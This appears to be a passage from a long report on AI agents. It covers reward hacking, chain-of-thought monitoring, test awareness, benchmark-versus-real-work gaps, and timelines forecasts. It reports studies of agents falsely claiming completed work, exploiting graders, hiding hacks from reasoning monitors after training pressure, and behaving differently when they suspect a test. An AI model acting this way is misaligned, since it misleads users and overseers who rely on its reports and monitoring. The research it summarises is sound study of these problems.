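The delivered agents were also unreliable. In 13 of 33 runs that added features to existing software, the resulting agent reported outcomes that its own logs or data contradicted. One documentation agent left four of its five required categories empty in every hidden case but still declared its work complete.

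A false report need not involve a plan to deceive. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that the model's written reasoning before a misleading report often contained no such plan, and sometimes only mentioned that the next step was to summarise the work. Models that cheated more on agent tasks also tended to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that doesn't exist. The false reports may therefore come partly from a general habit of producing plausible text, although the study calls its evidence for this weak.

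### AlphaEvolve's manual

Google's AlphaEvolve combines an evolutionary algorithm with a language model. The language model, rather than a random mutation procedure, writes changes to computer programs, and an evaluator scores each new program.

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, part of the guidance for users, warns of three ways this can go wrong:

- If the score adds up several goals, the search may pursue the easiest one and ignore the others. Floreano and Mondada avoided this problem in their corridor robot by multiplying the terms.
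- If breaking a rule only costs points, the search may accept the penalty. A delivery schedule that gains 30 points by exceeding drivers' legal hours and loses 20 for the breach still comes out 10 points ahead.
- The search may find inputs that make the evaluator return a falsely high score, for example by exploiting the way a computer handles extreme numbers. Feldt's evolved aircraft brakes did this in 1997.

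Evolutionary roboticists would also have recognized the remedies. Google Cloud advises users to keep the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see, and to test the winning programs on data held back from the search. It also suggests checking how long a program takes to run, because one that finishes in a few millionths of a second has probably stored the answer in advance.

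If a program keeps breaking a rule despite a large penalty, users can add a sentence to the task description saying that such solutions are invalid whatever they score. This works only because a language model can respond to written instructions. It would not have helped Sims or Feldt, who relied on random mutation.

### Models can describe the shortcut

Language models can often tell a shortcut from a solution, which evolved controllers could not do because nothing in them represented what their designers wanted. Prasad and colleagues looked for signs of this awareness in the runs that both of their automatic judges classed as reward hacking. For six of the seven agents, they found it in at least 88% of these runs, where the agent named the shortcut or questioned the method but still used it.

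Thaman found that models whose reasoning was visible explicitly justified 72% of their exploits. They usually presented the shortcut as an efficient way to work. One model considered changing the number of repetitions in a speed test to make a program look faster, and called this "simpler and more reliable than rewriting the algorithm".

Developers can have a second model read an agent's written reasoning and flag shortcuts, which nobody could do with Sims's swimmers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors that read the reasoning detect much more than monitors that see only actions and final answers, and that detection improves when the monitored model reasons at greater length. But 28% of the exploits in Thaman's sample had no explicit justification, so a monitor that relied on one would have missed them.

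The obvious next step is to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, and Google did something close to this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the figures, in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They come from a small run that was not part of any production model, so they do not measure how often Argon itself takes shortcuts.

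| What Google measured | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the model's reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Suppose the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model mentioned about 89 and did not mention 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, of which it mentioned about 80 and did not mention 46. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement.

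In a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already seen the same effect in 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, they found that one model could catch reward hacking by reading another's reasoning, but that strong training pressure on the reasoning taught the model to hide its hacking. Dragan and Popa cite the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

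### Models can recognise a test

Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Ofria's digital organisms could detect a test only by its fixed set of numbers. A language model has been trained on text about software tests and AI evaluations, so it can infer from an artificial-looking task that someone is probably checking its work, even if it has never seen that particular test before.

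Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reports an increase in "metagaming", its term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is outside the task's scenario. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. Apollo Research stresses that such reasoning is not harmful in itself. A model might use it to work out what an unclear task requires or which rules nobody enforces. The reasoning may also stop appearing in what the model writes, even if it still affects what the model does.

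If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, measured rates of reward hacking will be too low. Developers now look for related problems. Google's report on Argon, for example, discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of dangerous capabilities. But a test has to resemble ordinary use closely if the model is not to recognise it, and that is hard to arrange for rare or dangerous situations.

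### Falling rates and better graders

Some newer models hack less often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, compares that model with Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks that were impossible to do honestly, where the right response was to say that they were impossible.

| Impossible task | Instruction not to hack? | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
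| Coding | No | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Yes | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Operating a computer | No | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Operating a computer | Yes | 31.6% | 3.8% |

The newer model hacked less in every row and responded much better to the instruction. But a user can't always know that a task is impossible, and without the instruction the newer model still faked solutions to more than a third of the coding problems.

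Better graders can make a larger difference. Thaman repeated the 13-model test after restricting which files the agents could read, protecting the checking code, verifying each step and randomising intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks the agents completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The agents could evidently do most of the tasks without the shortcuts. GenProg, by contrast, produced no repairs once researchers strengthened its tests.

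These measures work best where a program can recalculate the correct answer. For a market analysis or a plan for a new product, the grader is often another language model, which may be open to persuasion. Thaman also expects stronger defences to help less as models find subtler exploits, unless developers keep improving the defences.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that training can work against the monitor. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for completing a task and loses a fixed penalty if a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays on average if

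p(break) − d × c > p(obey)

where p(break) and p(obey) are the chances of completing the task with and without breaking the rule, d is the chance of being caught and c is the penalty. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time by breaking the rule and 40% of the time by obeying it, a penalty of 1 deters it only when the monitor catches more than half of the violations. A penalty of 2 lowers that threshold to a quarter. But training also rewards any method of breaking the rule that the monitor tends to miss, so d may fall as training continues. Ofria's filter had the same weakness.

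Baum's argument is theoretical, and its strength depends on how often an agent comes across violations that the monitor misses. He adds that training a model to follow safety rules may not solve the problem, because a model that can tell safety training from ordinary task training could learn to obey the rules only during safety training.

Researchers disagree about whether learned reward hacking leads to other kinds of misbehaviour. *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to hack coding tasks also became more likely to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. The UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models in 2026. Its models learned to hack consistently, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs. Anthropic also reduced the wider misbehaviour by preventing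 the hacking or by adding more varied safety training.

Even a shortcut with no wider effects can keep working after deployment, like the Q\*bert trick, because for digital agents "the sim is real", as Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* puts it. If a customer's tests contain the same three parcels, the postage function will pass those tests too, and the customer may not discover the problem until the function misprices a fourth parcel.

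## How do agents' test scores compare with their results in real work?

Unrealistic training environments and weak graders are reasons to expect agents to do worse in real work than on tests. The most direct way to measure the gap is to give an agent a job that somebody needs done and have the people who normally do that job judge the result. This is slow and expensive, so few organisations have tried it. Most researchers instead build a simulated workplace and grade the work mostly with software.

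### Work judged by the people who do it

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on jobs its staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Staff grade the results by hand against a rubric, a list of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. In October 2026, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

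They warn that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the work, because the points the models missed may be the harder ones. For example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's house style but produced a cluttered chart where a designer at Epoch had drawn a simple one. By Epoch's standards, a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these jobs from an employee.

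The average leaves out a task that AI can already do. Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing such tasks, the test will always consist of work that models can't yet do, however much of Epoch's other work they take over.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives November results for six models. None met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so they are poor at judging whether a job is finished.

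Epoch also publishes an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 on this index and Fable 5.1 164, and the two also scored the same on Epoch's own work in October. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, roughly tied on the index too, but on the November work tasks they averaged 65% and 82% respectively.

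Epoch's tasks are few and come from a single research organisation, so another employer might see a smaller difference or the opposite one. But one odd task is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Epoch sorted the tasks into five categories in October. If it weighted them equally in November, the models would have had to differ by 85 points in one category for that category alone to produce the whole difference.

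Maintainers of open-source software, who decide which changes to accept, have also judged agents' work more strictly than automatic tests do. In March 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real projects. At that rate, an agent with a test score of 80% would produce an acceptable change about 40% of the time. METR adds that the agents had no human feedback, and that with it they might have fixed many of the rejected changes.

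*ARE-bench* (2026) is a little further from real employment, because it reuses work that researchers had already done with an AI assistant. It puts agents into real researchers' workspaces and counts a task as done only if the agent meets every requirement, including earlier ones that still apply. GPT-6.1 Sol did this in about 66% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 57%, while every other model stayed below 40%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 93% of the checks on whether it had delivered everything, so someone glancing at its files would have thought it had nearly always finished. But it passed all the checks on whether the contents were correct in only 47% of runs.

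### Information that agents find and leave out

ShellBench tests agents on 100 everyday tasks, giving them short requests and folders full of emails, receipts, calendars and spreadsheets. The OpenClaw Foundation released it in November 2026 with several partners, including Hugging Face and UC Berkeley. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the best of 13 models completed about six tasks in ten. Open-source harnesses did slightly better than Claude Code, but this result deserves some caution because OpenClaw makes one of the five harnesses in the test.

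Agents often failed at the end of a task by omitting important information that they had already found. About 51% of failures involved leaving out important information, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already found it, which amounts to about 44% of all failures. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of the tasks. If the same share applied to its failures, and nothing else was wrong with those answers, it would have scored about 79% had it included what it found.

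*EverydayBench* (2026), in which a judge scores each part of an agent's finished work from 1 to 5, describes the same problem. In one case, GPT-6.1 Sol found a point the user needed but left it out of the table and summary it delivered. The four strongest set-ups lost marks for missing an unstated need about 17 times per 100 parts, compared with 22 for cheaper ones. They lost marks for research almost as often as the cheaper ones, 30 times per 100 parts compared with 33.

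These agents had correct information about their surroundings but did not pass it on to the user, whereas a walking robot may fail because its simulator misrepresented the floor. A more realistic training environment would help the agents only if its grader also checked what they told the user.

Repeated trials lowered the results further. Rubio-Licht reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 75% in one ShellBench test, but 49% when OpenClaw repeated it twice. The lower figure is probably the share of tasks the model completed on all three attempts, since its overall average lies between the two figures. For a weekly job, that share is a better guide to whether somebody can stop checking the results.

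### One missing part fails the whole job

The widest gap between partial and complete success is in *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026), which describes 101 assignments at a simulated software company, each in a different real code repository. The agent starts with a short handover note and has to find out what to build from documents, old messages and 26 simulated colleagues. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests for new functions but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

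Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*, reports that the reference solution to an assignment adds nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files on average, and that the requirements are typically spread among six colleagues. The agent has eight hours. GPT-6 Astra finished 8 of the 101 assignments, Claude Opus 5.5 finished 7, and no other model finished more than one.

To isolate the effect of scattered requirements, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a complete specification at the start. Its share of passed tests rose from 63% to about 79%, so scattered requirements accounted for about 16 of the 37 percentage points it had been missing. The number of assignments it finished did not change. Seed Evolving, the other model in this comparison, gained about as many points and also finished no more assignments.

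The low completion rate therefore comes mainly from the rule that every test must pass, combined with work the agent could not do even with full instructions. As in a robot's 20-step job, the chances of success on each part multiply. If an assignment had about five and a half equally difficult, independent parts, a 63% chance on each would give the observed 8%. Raising that chance to 79% should have raised completion to about 27%, but completion stayed at 8%, so the parts were evidently not equally difficult. In most assignments, the specification helped with some parts while at least one other part still failed.

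Other tests show how much the size of the job matters:

| Test | Agent | Average score | Jobs with every check passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GameASG-Bench (making games) | GPT-6 Astra | 93% | 55% |
| Stripe Evals (connecting payment systems) | Several coding agents | 78% | 29% |
| SWE-CoWork, complete specification | GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 8% |
| SWE-CoWork, scattered requirements | GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 8% |

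The games figures come from *GameASG-Bench* (2026), and Stripe's come from Faisal (2026), in *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests*. Stripe's agents had nearly the same average score as GPT-6 Astra with a complete specification, but finished jobs almost four times as often. A forecaster therefore can't apply the drop from 63% to 8% to other test scores.

Whether an unfinished part matters depends on who finds it and when. A programmer can add a missing setting in five minutes if the agent mentions it, but Opus 5.5 often didn't. Of the 826 requirements it reported as complete, 255 failed their tests. It sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague, but it never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. It obtained 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Among the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% concerned requirements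 the agent had seen but not implemented correctly.

*Take It From Here* (2026) found a similarly low rate when agents took over existing projects. In the better of two conditions, agents delivered everything on 8% of 37 targets, averaged over six set-ups. The programs usually still built and their old functions still worked, so a team that checked only for breakage would not have noticed the failures.

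*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) reports a contrasting result. It tested 18 models on 56 simulated workdays, each with nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a project that the agent couldn't finish alone. To solve a day, the agent had to complete every duty and avoid every prohibited action. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 70% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55%, but 13 models solved less than 20%. The best agents can therefore coordinate with colleagues and meet an all-or-nothing standard, at least when the job does not also include writing thousands of lines of code.

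One language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played all the colleagues in SWE-CoWork. Simulated customers have often been too cooperative, and if these simulated colleagues were too, the real job would be harder than the test. But a real colleague might notice that the agent had gone quiet and ask how the work was going. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with people, so it is unknown whether the test is harder or easier than the real job, or by how much.

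### Why the scores do not form a trend

GDPx contains some of the hardest tasks. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, built it with 14 specialist suppliers and released it on 1 November 2026. Its 206 tasks come from 11 fields where the firm expects the strongest models to be most valuable, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that the best model at launch scored 12%.

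The low score is partly deliberate, because a test that every model fails leaves more room to measure later ones. The score is also lower because safety filters stop GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 from attempting some tasks in cybersecurity, biology and AI alignment. These refusals are real failures for a customer who needs the work done, but they are not evidence that the models lack the skill.

Kan and colleagues criticise two broader benchmarks, Agents' Last Exam and OpenAI's GDPval, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. They argue that AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Broader coverage makes more sense for measuring how much ordinary work agents can do. A model could score well on one kind of test and badly on the other.

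| Test | Setting | What the score counts | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's work tasks | A research group's own work | Average share of the rubric met | 82% |
| ARE-bench | Real researchers' workspaces | Tasks with every requirement met | 66% |
| ShellBench | Realistic personal and office files | Tasks completed | About 62% |
| ORGWorld | Simulated company | Workdays with every duty done and no prohibited action | 70% |
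| SWE-CoWork | Simulated software company | Assignments with every test passed | 8% |
| GDPx | Difficult specialist tasks | All-or-nothing in law and finance, with partial credit possible elsewhere | 19% |

The table would be misleading as a ranking of how well agents handle realistic work, because the most realistic test, which has the highest score, gives partial credit. By Epoch's stricter measure, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task.

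Repeating the same test with newer models shows progress better. On GDPx, the best score rose from 12% to 19.3% in less than four weeks, after Anthropic and OpenAI released new models. Fable's average on Epoch's tasks rose from 65% to 82% between October and November, a larger gain if Epoch kept the tasks and marking the same. GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra. Most of the studies here describe models that their makers had already replaced when the results appeared, or would replace soon after.

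Even the ranking of the models varies from test to test. GPT-6.2 Astra led on GDPx by about three points, and Fable 5.2 led on Epoch's work tasks by 17 points. A company therefore has to try the models on its own work before choosing one.

### People working with agents

In almost all the tests above, the agent works alone, but most people who use agents check and correct the agents' work. An agent that rarely finishes a job alone can still save time if its mistakes are easy to find and fix.

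Suppose a job takes a programmer eight hours, and an agent's draft is completely right 8% of the time. The programmer spends an hour checking the draft. If a flawed draft takes three more hours to repair, the job takes 3.8 hours on average, less than half the original time. If a flawed draft is so bad that the programmer has to start again, the average is 8.4 hours, so an agent with the same 8% completion rate makes the work slower.

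METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot meant to measure the benefit directly. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

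Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than comparing people who chose their own tools. But both groups had an AI model, so the figure measures the improvement from one model to another, not the benefit of having AI. The task also had an unusually clear measure of success, the program's running time. METR presents the work as a test of the method, and a single task cannot show how much faster people would do research in general.

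An earlier METR experiment found that experienced open-source developers took 20% longer to finish their tasks when they used AI tools in the first half of 2025. METR started a larger study that August, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the study's results were unreliable. More and more developers declined to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off.

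Those refusals spoiled the experiment, but they are good evidence of adoption, because the developers gave up paid work rather than do without the tools. Evolved robot controllers never had users who depended on them this much. People can be mistaken about how much a tool helps them, so we can't tell from the refusals how much time the tools save.

Estimates of the benefit are large but uncertain. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt the size of these figures. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that, on standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' output. Output rose less than the amount of code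 because people write more code when it is easier to produce, including code that was not worth writing before.

METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with AI assistance accounting for roughly 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. It also rests largely on tasks with clear answers, so it shares some of the test scores' weaknesses. Even so, Anthropic's staff use agents heavily in their real work, well beyond demonstrations.

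### Mathematics, where the gap almost disappears

A mathematical proof that is correct in a test is equally correct in a published paper. If a model writes a proof in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, the checker accepts it only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof's correctness does not depend on conditions that can differ between a test and real work, such as requirements a colleague left out or the friction of a floor.

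In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers, or roughly 325, came with code that a computer could check, so readers could verify those proofs without trusting OpenAI or the model. Mathematicians have to find any mistakes in the other papers themselves, and the three withdrawals are not enough to tell how many mistakes remain.

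The model had started with about 4,000 problems (Mowshowitz, 2026, *New Math from OpenAI*), so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. An agent that completed 9% of a company's assignments would be hard to leave unsupervised, because somebody would have to check which ones it had finished. With checkable proofs, a program can pick out the successes, and the failures waste little besides computing time.

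A small gap remains even here, because Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement expresses the original problem. Choosing a problem worth solving also takes judgement, and models have done much worse at that kind of work.

METR's latest tests include both kinds of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises them. METR rates a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, and it found that some of the models' abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical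 arguments.

Programming is harder to check automatically than mathematics but easier than these tasks. Reinforcement learning has improved agents' coding so much because a computer can check whether a program runs and passes its tests. But a computer cannot check whether the tests cover everything the customer wanted, and most of the unfinished work in SWE-CoWork would have looked finished to anyone who relied on the agent's report.

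## How much should the robot record change forecasts for AI agents?

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the one they want to predict. They use how often those cases succeeded, or how long they took, as a first estimate before considering what is special about the new case. This corrects for the common tendency of people working on a project to picture their plan more easily than the things that will delay it.

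The estimate depends on which cases are in the reference class, and language-model agents resemble several earlier technologies. The table takes the time each one took to get from an early milestone to some kind of real use, and adds that time to March 2024, when Cognition launched its coding agent Devin. The dates for the two operating systems come from Brooks.

| Earlier technology | Early milestone | Real use | Delay | Same delay for agents |
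|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved robot controllers | Khepera's corridor laps, 1994 | Hardly any so far | 32 years and counting | After 2056, if ever |
| Self-driving cars | Pittsburgh to San Diego, 1995 | Public driverless taxis in Phoenix, 2020 | 25 years | 2049 |
| Linux | Development begins, 1991 | Microsoft adopts it, 2012 | 21 years | 2045 |
| Unix | Development begins, 1969 | Commercial versions, about 1984 | 15 years | 2039 |
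| GPT-4's image input | Live demonstration, March 2023 | Release to paying users, September 2023 | 6 months | September 2024 |

The answers range from 2024 to never, so the choice of reference class nearly determines the forecast. The start and end dates matter too. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German motorway in 1987, and counting from then would add eight years to the self-driving delay. The endpoints also differ, since a feature that customers can try is a much earlier milestone than an operating system that a rival company adopts. Each row is also a single case, and people tend to remember such cases because they were unusually slow or fast.

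A safer approach is to ask what caused each delay in the robot record and whether the same cause affects AI agents. The people who disagree most about agents have different causes in mind.

### The case for slower forecasts

Brooks thinks bad forecasts come from confusing four processes that run at different speeds. A research idea takes 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype can spread within a year. Mass adoption of a finished product takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. A technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy.

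Brooks accepts that AI research can move quickly, with major improvements often arriving every six months or so once an idea works in the laboratory. But he argues that this pace doesn't show how soon businesses will reorganise around the result. When a reader suggested that the cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks called this the "this time is different mistake" and said people had made it in every one of his examples.

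Since 2018, Brooks has tested his judgement in public with dated predictions that he reviews every January. In January 2026 he concluded that they had held up well but were slightly too optimistic overall. But in many of them he predicted only that something would happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, for example, he marks as already correct his prediction that no robot will help elderly people with several physical tasks before 2028. That prediction would be correct whether such a robot arrived in 2029 or never. His record is therefore good evidence that technologies arrive later than their promoters promise, but weaker evidence of how much later.

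The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), that AI belongs with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but are not treated as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also say that a disappointing model, such as GPT-5 in 2025, is not a reason to adopt their view. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would not be enough to refute it.

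Narayanan has since applied the argument to AI research, in a note about Anthropic's chart of how much of the company's work AI does. He objects to treating different achievements as the same. A company can delegate a task to AI without fully automating it, automate many tasks without automating the whole process, and speed up the process without making faster progress.

Narayanan's precedent is software engineering. Many teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. It is unclear how much better off users are. Narayanan expects AI to take over any work that people understand well enough to specify as a task. People would do the essential but hard-to-formalise work between tasks, and their speed would limit everything else. He sets aside agents' current weaknesses in creativity and judgement because developers may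 soon overcome them, so better models alone would not refute his argument.

Unreliability could also slow adoption. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), a later paper that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote with colleagues, borrows four questions from fields such as aviation where failures can kill people: whether a system behaves the same way every time, whether it copes when conditions change, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how bad its failures are. Suppose two agents each get 90% of invoices right. One always fails on invoices in foreign currencies, so a manager can send those to a person. The other fails on a different tenth every week, so somebody has to check them all. The agents are equally capable, but only the first saves much work. The paper concludes that making a system more capable does not automatically make it more reliable.

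These arguments mostly concern how fast work changes across the economy. An AI company could replace its own researchers with AI years before most other employers changed anything, so a fast forecast for AI research and a slow one for the economy can both be right. Of these arguments, only Narayanan's note also applies inside AI companies.

### Which of the robots' problems do agents share?

Evolved controllers failed to reach regular use for several reasons, and most of these apply only weakly to agents.

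| What held evolved controllers back | Does it hold agents back? |
|---|---|
| Random controllers scored zero on hard tasks, so evolution had nothing to select | Rarely. A pretrained model usually succeeds in some attempts, and training can build on those |
| Simulators got friction and contact wrong | Not for code, which runs on real computers. Simulated customers and colleagues can still mislead |
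| The search exploited flaws in the score | Yes |
| Realistic trials were slow and wore out the robots | Not for short jobs on a computer. Yes for work whose results take months to appear |
| Somebody had to build every additional robot | No. A company only needs a free computer to run another copy |
| Engineers could already program most of the tasks that evolution could solve | Seldom. Agents do many jobs that previously needed a person |

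The last row may explain more than it seems to, because the buyer of a coding agent compares its cost with a programmer's salary, not with the cost of a program that already does the job. An agent that needs a lot of checking can therefore still be worth buying.

Copying also changes how improvements spread. Every copy of a language model is identical, so an improvement reaches all its users at once. The controller for OpenAI's robot hand, by contrast, lost most of its skill after engineers modified the hand and the simulator. But identical copies also make the same mistakes, and Narayanan warns that researchers who all rely on similar models may end up with similar ideas, which could slow science down even as each researcher gets more done.

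The strongest evidence against treating agents like evolved robots is that people pay for AI. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. At the early 2026 pace, it would grow eightfold in a year. Todd adds that competition from free models probably keeps prices below what the work is worth to customers.

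According to his own reviews, Brooks did not foresee how quickly SpaceX would increase launches of its Falcon 9 rocket, from 46 in its first eight years to a total of 582 after sixteen. He calls this growth of 38% a year very high for a complex technology. AI revenue grew by 220% in 2024 and 370% in 2025. Selling software is much easier than launching rockets, and some of this revenue comes from chatbots and from customers who may not stay. But growth this fast is hard to reconcile with a rule that software always takes 20 years to spread.

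### A forecast for 2027

One of the fastest forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a superhuman AI researcher has arrived once a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of them think this will probably happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

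Their main evidence is METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, about 80% of it due to AI, which they convert into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone. (Two to the power of 0.8 is about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given such a large effect by November a chance of less than 4%. They then estimated the arrival of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

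| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each further point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
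| Tom Davidson's toy model, if AI progress can feed itself through software alone | 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure | Median of February 2027 |

The full model gives a later date if it also has to match a smaller acceleration of 1.2-fold in May. The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use the METR estimate or Anthropic's internal figures. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual for some other reason, several of the estimates would all be too early. A result that the group's own model gave less than a 4% chance is a good reason to revise the model, but also a reason to check the measurement.

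Outsiders can check little of the evidence for this acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration falls from twofold to 1.4-fold when the analysis includes other companies' models. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

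Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why the estimate, if right, implies a far larger change in how researchers work. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If each had supplied half of the old growth and computing kept growing at its old rate, methods would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
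2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times.
3. The easiest discoveries come first. After several months of faster progress, the next ones take more work, which pushes the figure to perhaps ten times.

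Anthropic's staff informally estimated their speed-up from internal models at about twelve times, which fits. But such questions are hard to answer accurately. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports and concluded that the report's staff survey was little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

The group's forecasts have also changed a lot in a year. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value above all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. The forecasts then relied on the length of coding tasks that models could complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knew what length would be enough to replace programmers, or whether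 any finite length would. They added revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers as alternative guides.

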